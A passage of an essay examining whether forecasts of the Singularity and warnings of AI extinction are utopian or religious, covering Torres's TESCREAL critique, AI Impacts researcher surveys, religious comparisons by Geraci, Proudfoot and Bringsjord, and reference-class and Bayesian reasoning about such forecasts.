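| Altman, 2025 | Yes: the takeoff has started | Yes | Nearly: intelligence and energy become abundant | Only with good governance |

Only the essay by a seventeen-year-old meets every part of the test, and its author has spent most of his life since then arguing against that essay. The critics have more evidence on scarcity. Kurzweil and Altman both expect material scarcity to nearly end within decades, and the charge of false prediction can be applied to these specific forecasts.

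### The argument that caution is itself utopian

Torres, who helped to coin the acronym TESCREAL, thinks that tests of this kind miss the point. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, which Torres wrote shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023, argues that people call for caution because they are utopians. The argument has four steps:

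1. Most of the people who could ever exist would live in the far future, after humanity has spread into space.
2. Longtermists want that future to happen, and they think that AGI may be essential to it.
3. A badly built AGI would kill everyone, and the great future would be lost as well.
4. So they want to delay AGI until they are sure that it will lead to paradise.

Torres calls the disagreement between risk advocates and accelerationists a "family dispute". On a map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres would place the two an inch apart and the field of AI ethics three feet from both. The two camps differ over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of "effective accelerationism", puts the probability at or near zero, while many longtermists put it much higher. Torres thinks they would have little left to argue about if they could settle that question.

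The evidence for a common vision is good in some cases. Torres quotes MacAskill's statement that, if people in the future are sufficiently well off, a civilisation twice as large is "twice as good". The philosopher Toby Ord, another founder of effective altruism, writes that keeping humanity for ever as it is could squander "the greater part of our potential". Bostrom's classification from 2013 also supports Torres, because it counts a peaceful world that never reaches technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Anyone who accepts that classification must want caution to end at some point, because a permanent ban on advanced AI could also be a disaster if it kept humanity from ever reaching maturity.

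Other quotations are weaker evidence of utopian beliefs. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute joked that "doomer" is the word for an accelerationist about everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in Altman's place, said much the same of himself. These remarks show that both men are optimistic about technology in general, but a person can want more nuclear power stations, faster vaccine trials and cheaper housing without expecting an ideal society.

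A larger difficulty is that people can want caution without accepting the first two steps. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years is above 10 per cent, according to Scripps News. If he is right, the expected number of deaths among the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today is over 830 million, enough to justify drastic measures without counting anyone yet unborn. His estimate may be badly wrong, and many researchers think it is. But people who believe it have an ordinary reason to be afraid, whatever they think about humanity's future in space.

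The argument applies least well to people who want no superintelligence at all. The clearest counterexample is Bill Joy, whom Lanier criticised for accepting Kurzweil's forecast. Joy concluded in 2000 that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research altogether, even if the knowledge might lead to paradise. The protest group StopAI demands a permanent ban. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that companies should build powerful AI tools for particular purposes, but not general, autonomous systems that surpass people. He thinks the tools could deliver most of the benefits people hope for.

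Torres could reply that many proposed bans include conditions for lifting them. Yudkowsky and Soares object to superintelligence built with anything like present techniques, so they might welcome one built on a better understanding. This reply is fair, but it shows only that they would accept a good superintelligence if one were possible. Most people would accept a safe cure for ageing in the same way, so calling this group "utopian" adds little.

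Torres also says that the two camps' visions of the future are, "in practice", almost indistinguishable. But a government that has to decide about AI this year can easily tell the camps apart, because one asks it to stop companies from training larger systems and the other asks it to leave those companies alone.

### What utopian and anti-utopian writing have in common

The resemblance Torres noticed does exist in how the two sides write. In the 1990s Rob Kling, who studied the social effects of computing, compared books and articles that promised wonders from computers with those that predicted horrors, and found that they followed the same conventions. Both present the technology as the main cause of what happens, with much the same effect everywhere. They leave out most of the budgets, rivalries, habits and compromises that decide how an organisation uses a computer. Utopian stories contain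 hardly any conflict, and anti-utopian stories leave little room for people to cooperate and change the outcome. Kling preferred what he called social realism, which describes how particular people use particular machines.

The same complaint can be made about stories of extinction. Soares told Scripps News that a self-improving AI might start making its own life forms in an automated biological laboratory. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, answered with the kind of detail Kling found lacking. He said that making a virus depends on the sequence, the temperature, the order of the steps and the surroundings, and that one misplaced piece can make the whole thing collapse. He added that if it were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

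Xing's reply does not settle the matter, because a superintelligence would by definition be better at such work than any biologist. But appealing to the definition follows the convention Kling described, of treating the machine's power as the answer to every practical question. Amodei's essay on the benefits of AI is more realistic than most writing on either side, because he spends several pages on what slows intelligence down, such as the time cells take to grow and the laws on clinical trials.

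Kling's finding is about genre. An author who dreads the future can leave out the same steps as one who hopes for it without being a utopian, but readers should ask both authors about those steps.

### Digital utopians and Luddites

In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, instead sorted the participants by when they expected AI to reach human level and whether they thought that would be good. "Digital utopians" expect it within decades and are sure it will be good. His main example is Larry Page, a founder of Google, who argued at a party that digital life is the natural next step in the evolution of the cosmos and that people should let it go free. "Techno-sceptics" think human-level AI is so hard to build that it won't arrive for a very long time, so there is no point in worrying about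 it now. Members of the "beneficial-AI movement" think it may well come this century and that a good result is possible but needs hard work.

This classification makes most risk advocates opponents of the utopians. Tegmark belongs to the third group himself, so he has a reason to separate it from the utopians. His groups also depend on how certain people are about the outcome, so someone who shares all of Page's hopes but doubts that they will come true does not count as a utopian. Torres and Tegmark disagree almost entirely because Torres classifies people by their hopes and Tegmark by their confidence.

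Others accused the same risk advocates of the opposite fault, hostility to technology. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, gave its yearly "Luddite Award" to scientists and public figures who had warned that AI could doom humanity. It had named Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates among them. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, so the label is a poor fit for Musk, who owns a rocket company, and Gates, who co-founded Microsoft. The award and the charge of utopianism could both be partly right about someone who welcomes every technology except AI, but neither is a reason to think that he is wrong about AI.

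### What AI researchers expect

A handful of authors is too small a sample to show how common their beliefs are. The best evidence comes from four surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences, run by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Respondents answered questions about "high-level machine intelligence", which means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

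In the first survey, researchers divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers:

| Long-run effect | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad (for example, human extinction) | 5% |

The figures add up to 80 per cent because each is the median answer to one part of the question, and different people are in the middle each time. In 2016, the researchers' median probability for an extremely good outcome was four times that for an extremely bad one. But the question's example of an extremely good outcome was rapid growth in human flourishing, which is a much lower standard than an ideal society. A researcher could give that outcome a high probability and still expect crime, envy and bad government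 to continue.

In the same survey, 29 per cent of researchers thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely. So even belief in an intelligence explosion, which the hope of utopia builds on, was a minority view among researchers at the time.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey found few confident optimists or pessimists, and many respondents combined hope with fear. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome. The optimists who saw a risk of extinction do not fit Gendron's description of a utopian, because someone who is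 sure that plenty will end every evil would not give extinction a 5 per cent chance.

The newest survey results came out in September 2026, although the researchers answered in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It is not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate of the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, the mean among 1,489 people was 18.2 per cent. About half of them gave at least 10 per cent, and about a quarter gave at least 25 per cent.

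As is typical of the press, Portfolio reports the fears at length and gives no figure for extremely good outcomes. Of the respondents, 34 per cent would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster than it does now, while 34 per cent preferred a slower pace and 29 per cent the present one. A reader who knows only the extinction figure might think them more pessimistic than they are. Evidently, many researchers either see a serious risk and still want faster development, or see little risk and don't feel a need to speed up.

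Respondents also disagree widely, which the average does not show. Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that answers in a December 2024 survey were 1 per cent at the lower quartile, 10 per cent at the median and 25 per cent at the upper quartile. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. This disagreement makes it hard to attribute a single belief, utopian or apocalyptic, to the whole field.

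### How far to trust the surveys

Nine out of ten invited researchers did not answer in 2024. People who care strongly about the subject may have been more willing to reply, although the journal version of the 2023 study, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), found that most groups had responded at similar rates. The direction of any bias is also uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people who choose a career in AI may be those who are optimistic about what it can achieve. The 2024 sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, because they now publish less.

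Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, the median year for machines that do every *task* better than people was 2042, but for machines that could do every *occupation* it was 2098. An occupation is made of tasks, so the answers are hard to reconcile. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the previous round. He thought it made no sense that respondents gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years after it had become better at everything.

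Answers to the extinction question vary less. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who finished the 2023 survey answered two of four versions of a question about outcomes of this kind. The median was 5 per cent for three versions and 10 per cent for the other. This consistency doesn't show that the researchers are right. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gives a figure of 10 to 20 per cent himself, but he said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as Axios reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

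An open question produced different answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and concludes that most are not concerned about that threat. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry, according to Portfolio. Both results can be true, because a person may think there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe some day and still worry more about fake videos this year. In the AI Impacts survey itself, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

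In the most recent poll, from October 2026, the magazine Cybernews asked 103 researchers about the long-run effect of AI on humanity. Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn about the greatest risk of AI") that 48.5 per cent expected the effect to be very good or fairly good, and 9.7 per cent expected it to be extremely negative. With a sample this small, the true share of optimists could easily be ten points higher or lower.

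### What the worried expect

Most AI researchers are not risk advocates, so a critic may say that these surveys cover the wrong people. Smaller studies have sampled people closer to those accused of utopianism. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research, the first step in Good's argument, as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics doubted explosive growth more than the company researchers did. So most of this group seem to see an intelligence explosion mainly as a danger.

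Leaders of the movement against existential risk are gloomier still. In February 2026, 59 of the people due to attend a private meeting on the subject let the organisers publish their questionnaire answers. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100 was 25 per cent, and the mean was 34 per cent. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience chose to attend, so this figure is weak evidence of what other people believe.

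The median leader thus gives a 75 per cent chance to a future in which AI neither kills people nor permanently takes away their power. The estimate does not distinguish between a paradise and a world much like this one with better software. The older surveys of LessWrong readers came a little closer to measuring hope, since they included questions about the year in which the Singularity would happen and the likelihood that someone now alive would reach the age of 1,000. The regular survey of effective altruists mostly covers which causes deserve money and effort, and a person can rank AI risk first for several reasons.

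None of these surveys asks whether an end to scarcity would also end cruelty, oppression and war, which is the question the charge depends on. They also don't ask whether people would be content if nobody ever built a superintelligence. That second question would test Torres's argument directly, because someone who accepts Bostrom's classification should consider this a terrible loss, while Bill Joy would be relieved.

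### The signatories of 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that companies can do it safely and controllably. Its preamble says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, then lists fears that range from unemployment and loss of freedom to human extinction.

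The early signatories had little else in common. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, signed it. So did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Pope on AI, also signed.

Torres's four steps do not describe this group. Signing the text commits a person to the prohibition and the conditions for lifting it, but each signatory can have a private reason. Some of the scientists may hope for a good superintelligence one day, which the two conditions would allow. The wish for a digital paradise is an unlikely reason for Bannon, who regularly attacks transhumanism, or for Benanti, a Franciscan friar whose hope of eternal life is presumably religious.

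## Is belief in the Singularity a religion?

Benanti's Church teaches that history will end with the resurrection of the dead and a last judgement. According to many critics, people who expect a Singularity believe much the same story, with machines in place of God. Critics often joke that the Singularity is "the rapture of the nerds", a phrase that the science fiction writers Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used as the title of a 2012 novel. In the rapture that many American evangelicals expect, Christ takes true believers up to heaven and leaves everyone else to face a period of disasters.

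In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, an interview with Kurzweil, Doctorow wrote that he could not tell whether the Singularity was "a technical belief system or a spiritual one". The headline of Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* is more definite and calls it science fiction's "faith-based initiative".

### Five features of the rapture

| Feature | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and Soares |
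|---|---|---|
| An imminent break in history | Yes, in 2045 | Yes, and soon, unless governments stop the work |
| Judgement or destruction | Destruction is possible, but he does not expect it | Destruction without judgement: everyone dies, whatever they believed |
| Immortality | Yes, through medicine and later through software | Only as a hope for some other future |
| An all-powerful being | Nearly: intelligence without known limits, which people merge with | Nearly: a superintelligence that nobody can stop and that does not care about people |
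| A chosen few who know | Weakly: few people see what is coming, but it reaches everyone | Partly: few people see the danger, but seeing it saves nobody |

Kurzweil fits the comparison with religion fairly well. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he complained that traditional religion had mainly served to make death look acceptable, so he saw his own project as an alternative. The theologian Cole-Turner (2012) compared him with Hal Lindsey, who wrote popular Christian books about the end of the world.

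The comparison to the rapture fits risk advocates less well, because the rapture is good news for the people who believe in it. Konstantinou reports in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that when an interviewer asked Yudkowsky for advice to young listeners, he told them not to expect a long life. Someone who wanted a belief to calm their fear of death would be unlikely to choose this one. But alarm can be attractive in other ways. Becker, quoted by Konstantinou, thinks that worrying about extinction can provide "some enjoyable escapism", and a person who believes that a few researchers must save the world may like being one of them. This is only a guess about motives.

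The resemblance was closer when Yudkowsky was young. In 1998 he wrote, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity." He sided with it without knowing whether it would improve people or take them apart for their atoms, which sounds like devotion to a higher power. He later gave up that allegiance, but Singler, who studies religion and AI, still finds religious themes and stories in communities that are openly atheist, look down on religion and aim to perfect human reasoning.

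### Where the story came from

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western technology has had religious aims for about a thousand years. Some medieval monks came to see the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost in the Fall. Noble traced this idea through Francis Bacon and the Freemasons to the people behind nuclear weapons, space flight, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering. He thought it had made them neglect ordinary human needs. If he is right, religious hopes inspired many projects that worked, including the Moon landings, which succeeded regardless of what the astronauts and engineers believed.

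Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a narrower argument in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). As Geraci and Robinson summarise it, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrowed the structure of their popular books from Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world, such as 4 Ezra and Revelation. In those texts, the world is split between good and evil, the faithful feel out of place in it, and God replaces it with a new world whose inhabitants have purified bodies. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, the split is between mind and flesh, people feel trapped in slow and mortal bodies, and the new world is a world of machines where people live on as software.

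In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci goes further and says that these beliefs result from the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. He notes that other approaches to robots and AI are common in Japan. That would help explain why the story appeals to Americans, but it is not evidence about whether machines can design better machines. The promise of a new world has a long religious history, but Good's argument is mostly absent from religious sources. The philosopher David Chalmers, replying to commentaries on his own work about the Singularity, observed that very few of the theological works one commentator had discussed involve an intelligence explosion.

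Stross traced part of transhumanism to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox librarian and teacher. In *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, one reader answered that these roots matter only if transhumanists today still share one of Fyodorov's mistakes. This is a useful standard, because a critic who cannot point to such a mistake is judging the belief by its origin alone, which is the genetic fallacy.

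In one post, a defender of the accused likewise links the critics' arguments to religion. According to the post, Gebru and Torres's attacks on millenarianism (the belief that a great upheaval will bring in an ideal age) repeat what theologians wrote in the early and middle twentieth century, when they argued over whether history is bound to progress towards God's kingdom. The writer traces those arguments back to Catholic and Anglican attacks on Calvinism. The post gives no sources and condenses the critics' supposed beliefs into an acronym even longer than TESCREAL, and one reader asked whether it was satire. The history may well be wrong, but even if it is right, Gebru and Torres could still have a good case against longtermism, just as Kurzweil could have a good case for the Singularity even if his ideas have religious roots.

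### Salvation by software

In the blog post "Rapture of the Nerds, Not", Steven Kaas separates the causal claims about AI from the promise of salvation. The claim that AI systems will improve AI systems is just as likely if we drop the promise of immortality. The rapture can't be separated from God and heaven in this way, because God's decision brings it about.

Kaas's distinction also shows where the religious comparison is strongest. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot examined the claim that people will survive death as software, which she found in Kurzweil, Moravec, Bostrom and the physicist Frank Tipler. Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern of information. But he admits that if someone copied his mind into a machine while he was still alive, the copy would not be him. Proudfoot points out that in that case the pattern alone does not make the person, but Kurzweil keeps the theory as his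 "personal philosophy". She compares this with Voltaire's definition of faith as believing what our understanding tells us is false.

Moravec expects future machines to bring back the dead by working out the whole human past from a vast number of clues. Proudfoot replies that the clues would fit many possible pasts, and that nobody has explained how the machines would know which one happened or why they would care. Bostrom says that ordinary words cannot describe the happiness of enhanced people, and Proudfoot responds by quoting the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who said the same about the soul's bliss in the next world.

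These are good objections to an afterlife in software. But Proudfoot adds that they do not make the Singularity hypothesis false, and a person can accept all of them and still fear superintelligence. Francis Heylighen agrees with much of her criticism but thinks someone might remain the same person if electronic parts replaced their body bit by bit.

Chalmers shares some of these hopes. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reported that Chalmers said in a talk that he hoped a later AI would reconstruct him from scans, books and videos. But Chalmers also wrote the most careful version of the argument for an intelligence explosion, and readers can check its steps without sharing his hope.

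### The argument that believers have only faith

The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord has made the most systematic attempt to show that belief in the Singularity rests on faith. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) outlined the argument in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, and Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012) completed it under the same title. Fideism is the view that faith is independent of reason or even opposed to it (*Fideism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

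By the Singularity they mean the arrival, within a century, of machines vastly more intelligent than people. They compare it with the miracles of Christianity, because it would be hugely important, nobody has seen it and it is far away in time. They allow three attitudes to beliefs of this kind:

- Rationalism: the believer needs a valid deductive argument in which every premise is at least probable.
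- Empiricism: the believer needs direct perception of the thing, perhaps with some deduction added.
- Fideism: the believer goes ahead with little or no evidence, so every argument for the belief has at least one premise that is no more likely true than false.

Nobody has perceived a superintelligence, so the case depends on an argument. They take Good's, in the form that Chalmers gave it:

1. There will be AI as intelligent as people.
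2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is, there will be superintelligence.

The argument is valid, so they ask how likely its premises are, starting with whether they are certain. The first premise is not certain, because the human mind might do things that no ordinary computer can. Mathematicians have defined machines that can do such things, including some that run through infinitely many steps. If brains were like these machines, but AI and the process of building it were not, AI would never reach the human level. Nobody has ruled this out, so they conclude that the premise is not beyond reasonable doubt either.

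Next they ask whether we can see human-level AI coming. In 2012 they answered that "a sharp toddler" was far better at conversation than any machine, and that no machine could program functions simple enough for a beginners' class.

The critics also doubt that the premises are even probable, because machines still could not program as well as a mediocre novice, although research on reasoning goes back to Aristotle. They concede that this "isn't much of an argument," but they also argue that people who expect AI to surpass human intelligence should be able to explain how the two would differ. The critics had found no such explanation anywhere. They conclude that believers have only faith, though the belief could still turn out to be true.

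Their observations about machines are out of date. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject and can usually write a working program to compute a simple function within seconds. They still make mistakes, and they learn from vastly more words than any toddler hears. But the three writers used the failures of 2012 as evidence that human-level AI was unlikely, so the successes since then should make it seem more likely to them. If evidence can change the estimate in this way, believing that human-level AI is likely doesn't seem much like religious faith.

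The idea that minds surpass computers has not done much better. William Rapaport points out in his draft *Will AI Succeed?*, written for a debate with Bringsjord, that no proof of it has won general acceptance. Chalmers, answering a related article by Bringsjord, notes that a mouse and Einstein may both be ordinary computers in the mathematical sense, which leaves room for computers much more intelligent than Einstein. If brains do rely on some natural process that computers cannot imitate, engineers might learn to build machines that use it.

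### Chalmers's version

The main question is whether the argument is good, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, offered reasons for each premise. He gave two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it. Evolution also produced intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. For AI beyond the human level, he argued that engineers can usually improve a method that works. He admitted that this is not true of every method, since people can produce human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at sex would not make the children more intelligent.

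The step to superintelligence depends on David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", which says that more intelligent designers can always create systems that surpass them by a similar margin. He thought opponents could best resist the argument by denying this thesis. For example, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence might lead to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The improvements would never stop, but intelligence would level off at about 21 per cent above where it began, far short of superintelligence.

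Chalmers also showed that the argument doesn't need the disputed word "intelligence", which answers the complaint that nobody has said what the difference would be. AI only has to become better than people at something like programming. If better programmers can write systems that program better still, and other important abilities improve along with programming, the explosion follows.

He was cautious about dates. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He also said that war, lack of interest or a deliberate ban could prevent the whole process. His argument may fail, but he states what would make it fail, which people who rely on faith do not usually do.

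Even if all the arguments for the Singularity were bad, most believers would not be fideists. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Stross argued, about the 2011 abstract, that people who think they need evidence and think they have it are at worst wrong. A jury that convicts an innocent man because of a forged letter has made a mistake about evidence, but it has not acted on faith.

The rationalist standard has a flaw as well. Suppose each of the three premises has a 60 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it. Each is probable, so the argument meets the standard. But the chance that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, so a "rationalist" could believe something that is probably false.

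A more sensible person would not believe the conclusion but would still take a 22 per cent chance seriously, and the framework does not allow for this attitude. Chalmers thinks that even a 1 per cent chance of a Singularity in the next century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it.

### From resemblance to policy

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, moves from religious history to a conclusion about government. Thelot describes six stages of millenarian stories and finds each of them in writing about AI:

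| Stage | In stories about AI |
|---|---|
| A flawed world | Bodies and minds are imperfect |
| A prophecy | AI will free people from their bodies |
| A time of trials | People lose their jobs and society is in turmoil |
| Danger to all humanity | A superintelligence does not share human values |
| Rescue by a higher power | A brilliant researcher gives it the right values |
| Utopia | Abundance, settlements on other planets and digital life for ever |

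Hardly anyone tells the whole story of prophecy, danger and utopia. The prophecy and the utopia come mostly from optimists like Kurzweil, and the danger mostly from risk advocates. Thelot also writes that the expected cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary" for paradise. But Yudkowsky and Soares think governments can prevent the cataclysm, and they don't expect paradise to follow if it happens.

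Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected the end of the world, and infers from the similarities between such prophecies and the warnings about AI that the warnings should concern policymakers less. Even if the two matched perfectly, that conclusion would follow only if the warnings had no better evidence behind them than the prophecies had. Thelot summarises the case for AI risk but never tests it, so the essay doesn't establish this premise.

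Thelot's example of how a secular story might end in rescue, in which scientists divert an asteroid at the last second, shows why the premise matters. A real asteroid warning could go through most of the six stages, with a prophecy, a panic, a threat to everyone and a rescue by experts. A government would still be foolish to ignore it if the astronomers had calculated the orbit correctly. Medieval prophets had no such calculations to support their warnings, and the six stages leave out this difference.

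A critic could supply the missing premise by showing that the arguments about AI are bad, as Bringsjord and his co-writers tried to do, or by treating failed prophecies as a reference class. But the critic's case would then depend on those objections or on the record of failed prophecies, and the likeness to the Book of Revelation would add little.

Thelot's question about who gets saved is better. If AI companies develop treatments that only rich people can afford, governments will have to decide how to respond, and they can do that without taking a position on the Apocalypse.

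### Errors to look for

The comparison with religion is most useful as a warning about particular mistakes. The sociologist James Hughes made this case from inside the accused movements, as a director of the World Transhumanist Association at the time, according to Cannon (2008), *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008) appeared in a book edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, and Hughes gave a talk on the subject, *Avoiding millennialist cognitive biases*, at a conference on global catastrophic risks the same year.

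Hughes also finds the millennial impulse in secular movements, including revolutionary socialism and fascism, which claimed to rest on science, the people or the state. He thinks this impulse leads people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks, become fatalistic, and respond to danger inappropriately. The fatalism has a precedent among Christians who expected Christ to return soon and put everything right, and so often saw little point in reforming the world first. Hughes wants people to know about these biases so that they can separate well-founded estimates of risk from the "psycho-cultural baggage" that comes with them. He does not conclude that the risks are imaginary.

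A recent psychological study gives some evidence that such beliefs affect how people respond to danger. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that many people expect the world to end soon, and that the details of their beliefs help predict whether they want to prevent threats such as climate change and AI or ignore them.

Overconfidence is the easiest of these errors to check. Konstantinou reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5 per cent and Soares at more than 95 per cent. If an argument depends on five steps all being true, each step needs a probability of about 99.9 per cent for the conclusion to reach 99.5. We can be that sure of few claims about a technology that does not yet exist. Konstantinou doubts the step from wanting some power to wanting as much as possible, since a person who wants to cross the street does not set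 out to conquer the city. He still thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss their book.

It is fairer to accuse optimists of fatalism than people who warn about AI risk. Someone who is sure technology will make everything turn out well has little reason to prepare for anything else. Yudkowsky sounds fatalistic when he talks to young people about their future, but he also campaigns for a treaty, which would make no sense if he thought nothing could help.

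Critics can also underestimate a danger, one of the errors Hughes lists. A person who hears a warning about AI and immediately thinks of failed prophets may stop worrying before looking at the evidence.

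## Have the forecasts been distorted by hope?

A critic can use failed prophecies as evidence without calling anyone religious. In January 2010, a LessWrong user called taw did this using reference classes, which are sets of similar past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. Taw said that people had predicted the coming of a new world, good or evil, a great many times, with a success rate of zero, and that beliefs in almost all-powerful beings had the same record. Taw thought belief in the Singularity belonged to both classes and so deserved a very low probability, whatever detailed arguments its supporters could give.

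This charge is better than most accusations of wishful thinking because it doesn't depend on knowing what anyone wants. If hope regularly leads people to expect radical changes that never happen, the record will contain their failed predictions.

Experiments support this way of reasoning for everyday tasks. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline. They would have made a better forecast by ignoring their plans and relying on that past experience, which psychologists call taking the outside view.

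### A class to suit every answer

Yudkowsky replied that a student's next essay resembles the earlier ones as closely as they resemble one another. A self-improving AI has no such set of similar past cases, so people can choose the comparison class that gives the answer they already expect. Yudkowsky would have grouped it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which anyone who expected things to go on as before would have been wrong. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with earlier jumps in economic growth, such as the one after the invention of farming, and inferred that the next jump would make the economy double every week or two. Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

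The reference class problem is much older than the debate about AI. *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who observed in 1949 that one event can belong to many classes, each of which may give it a different probability. Computer scientists have since found ways to make a model agree with the statistics of many classes at once, and *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* recommends one of them. But these methods need statistics, which nobody has for machines that surpass people.

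Taw's readers suggested several classes with better records, including inventions that scientists had declared impossible, such as flying machines, and great changes in society, such as the Industrial Revolution. Others replied that everyone who expected the future to be just like the past has also been wrong. That reply misses the point, because a person can doubt the Singularity and still expect plenty of change. The record of extinction predictions can only contain failures, because nobody would be left to record a success.

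Yudkowsky's reply shows that the record doesn't settle the matter, but the record is still relevant. Some reference classes are better than others because they group cases by what caused their outcomes. Most prophets of a new world failed because they had no way of knowing the future. A fair class for AI forecasters would therefore contain people who used similar methods, such as extending trends in technology. Those people's results are easier to check than taw's claim about all of history.

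### How far the starting point decides the answer

Bayes's rule shows how much a bad record should count against new evidence. It multiplies the prior odds of a belief by how many times more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

Suppose that, based on the record of failed prophecies, we give the Singularity a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this century, or odds of 1 to 999. (All the numbers here are invented.) Then engineers build a machine that does original scientific work, and we judge this ten times as likely in a world heading for a Singularity as in one that is not. The odds become 10 to 999, or about 1 per cent. A second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength raises them to 100 to 999, or about 9 per cent. A third raises the chance to about 50 per cent.

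| Starting chance | After evidence of 10 to 1 | After 100 to 1 | After 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 92% | 99% |

Strong evidence, say 100 times more likely if the Singularity is coming than if it is not, would raise a starting estimate of 1 in 1,000 to only about 9 percent, but would raise an estimate of 1 in 10 to about 92 percent. Two people can therefore agree about every new machine and still disagree about whether the Singularity is likely, and much of the quarrel between sceptics and believers could have this form. Three test results that all reflect the same improvement in AI should count roughly as one, because they are not independent evidence.

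The starting chance of 1 in 1,000 also needs a defence. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes is 1/(*n* + 2). For the list of more than 200 failed dates for the end of the world that Thelot mentions, that gives about 1/202, or half of one per cent, which is five times the sceptic's figure. This is only a rough estimate, because the rule assumes that the cases are alike and that every success rate was equally likely before counting. But it shows why "it has never happened" can't justify a probability of zero. Someone who starts at zero will stay there whatever engineers build, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

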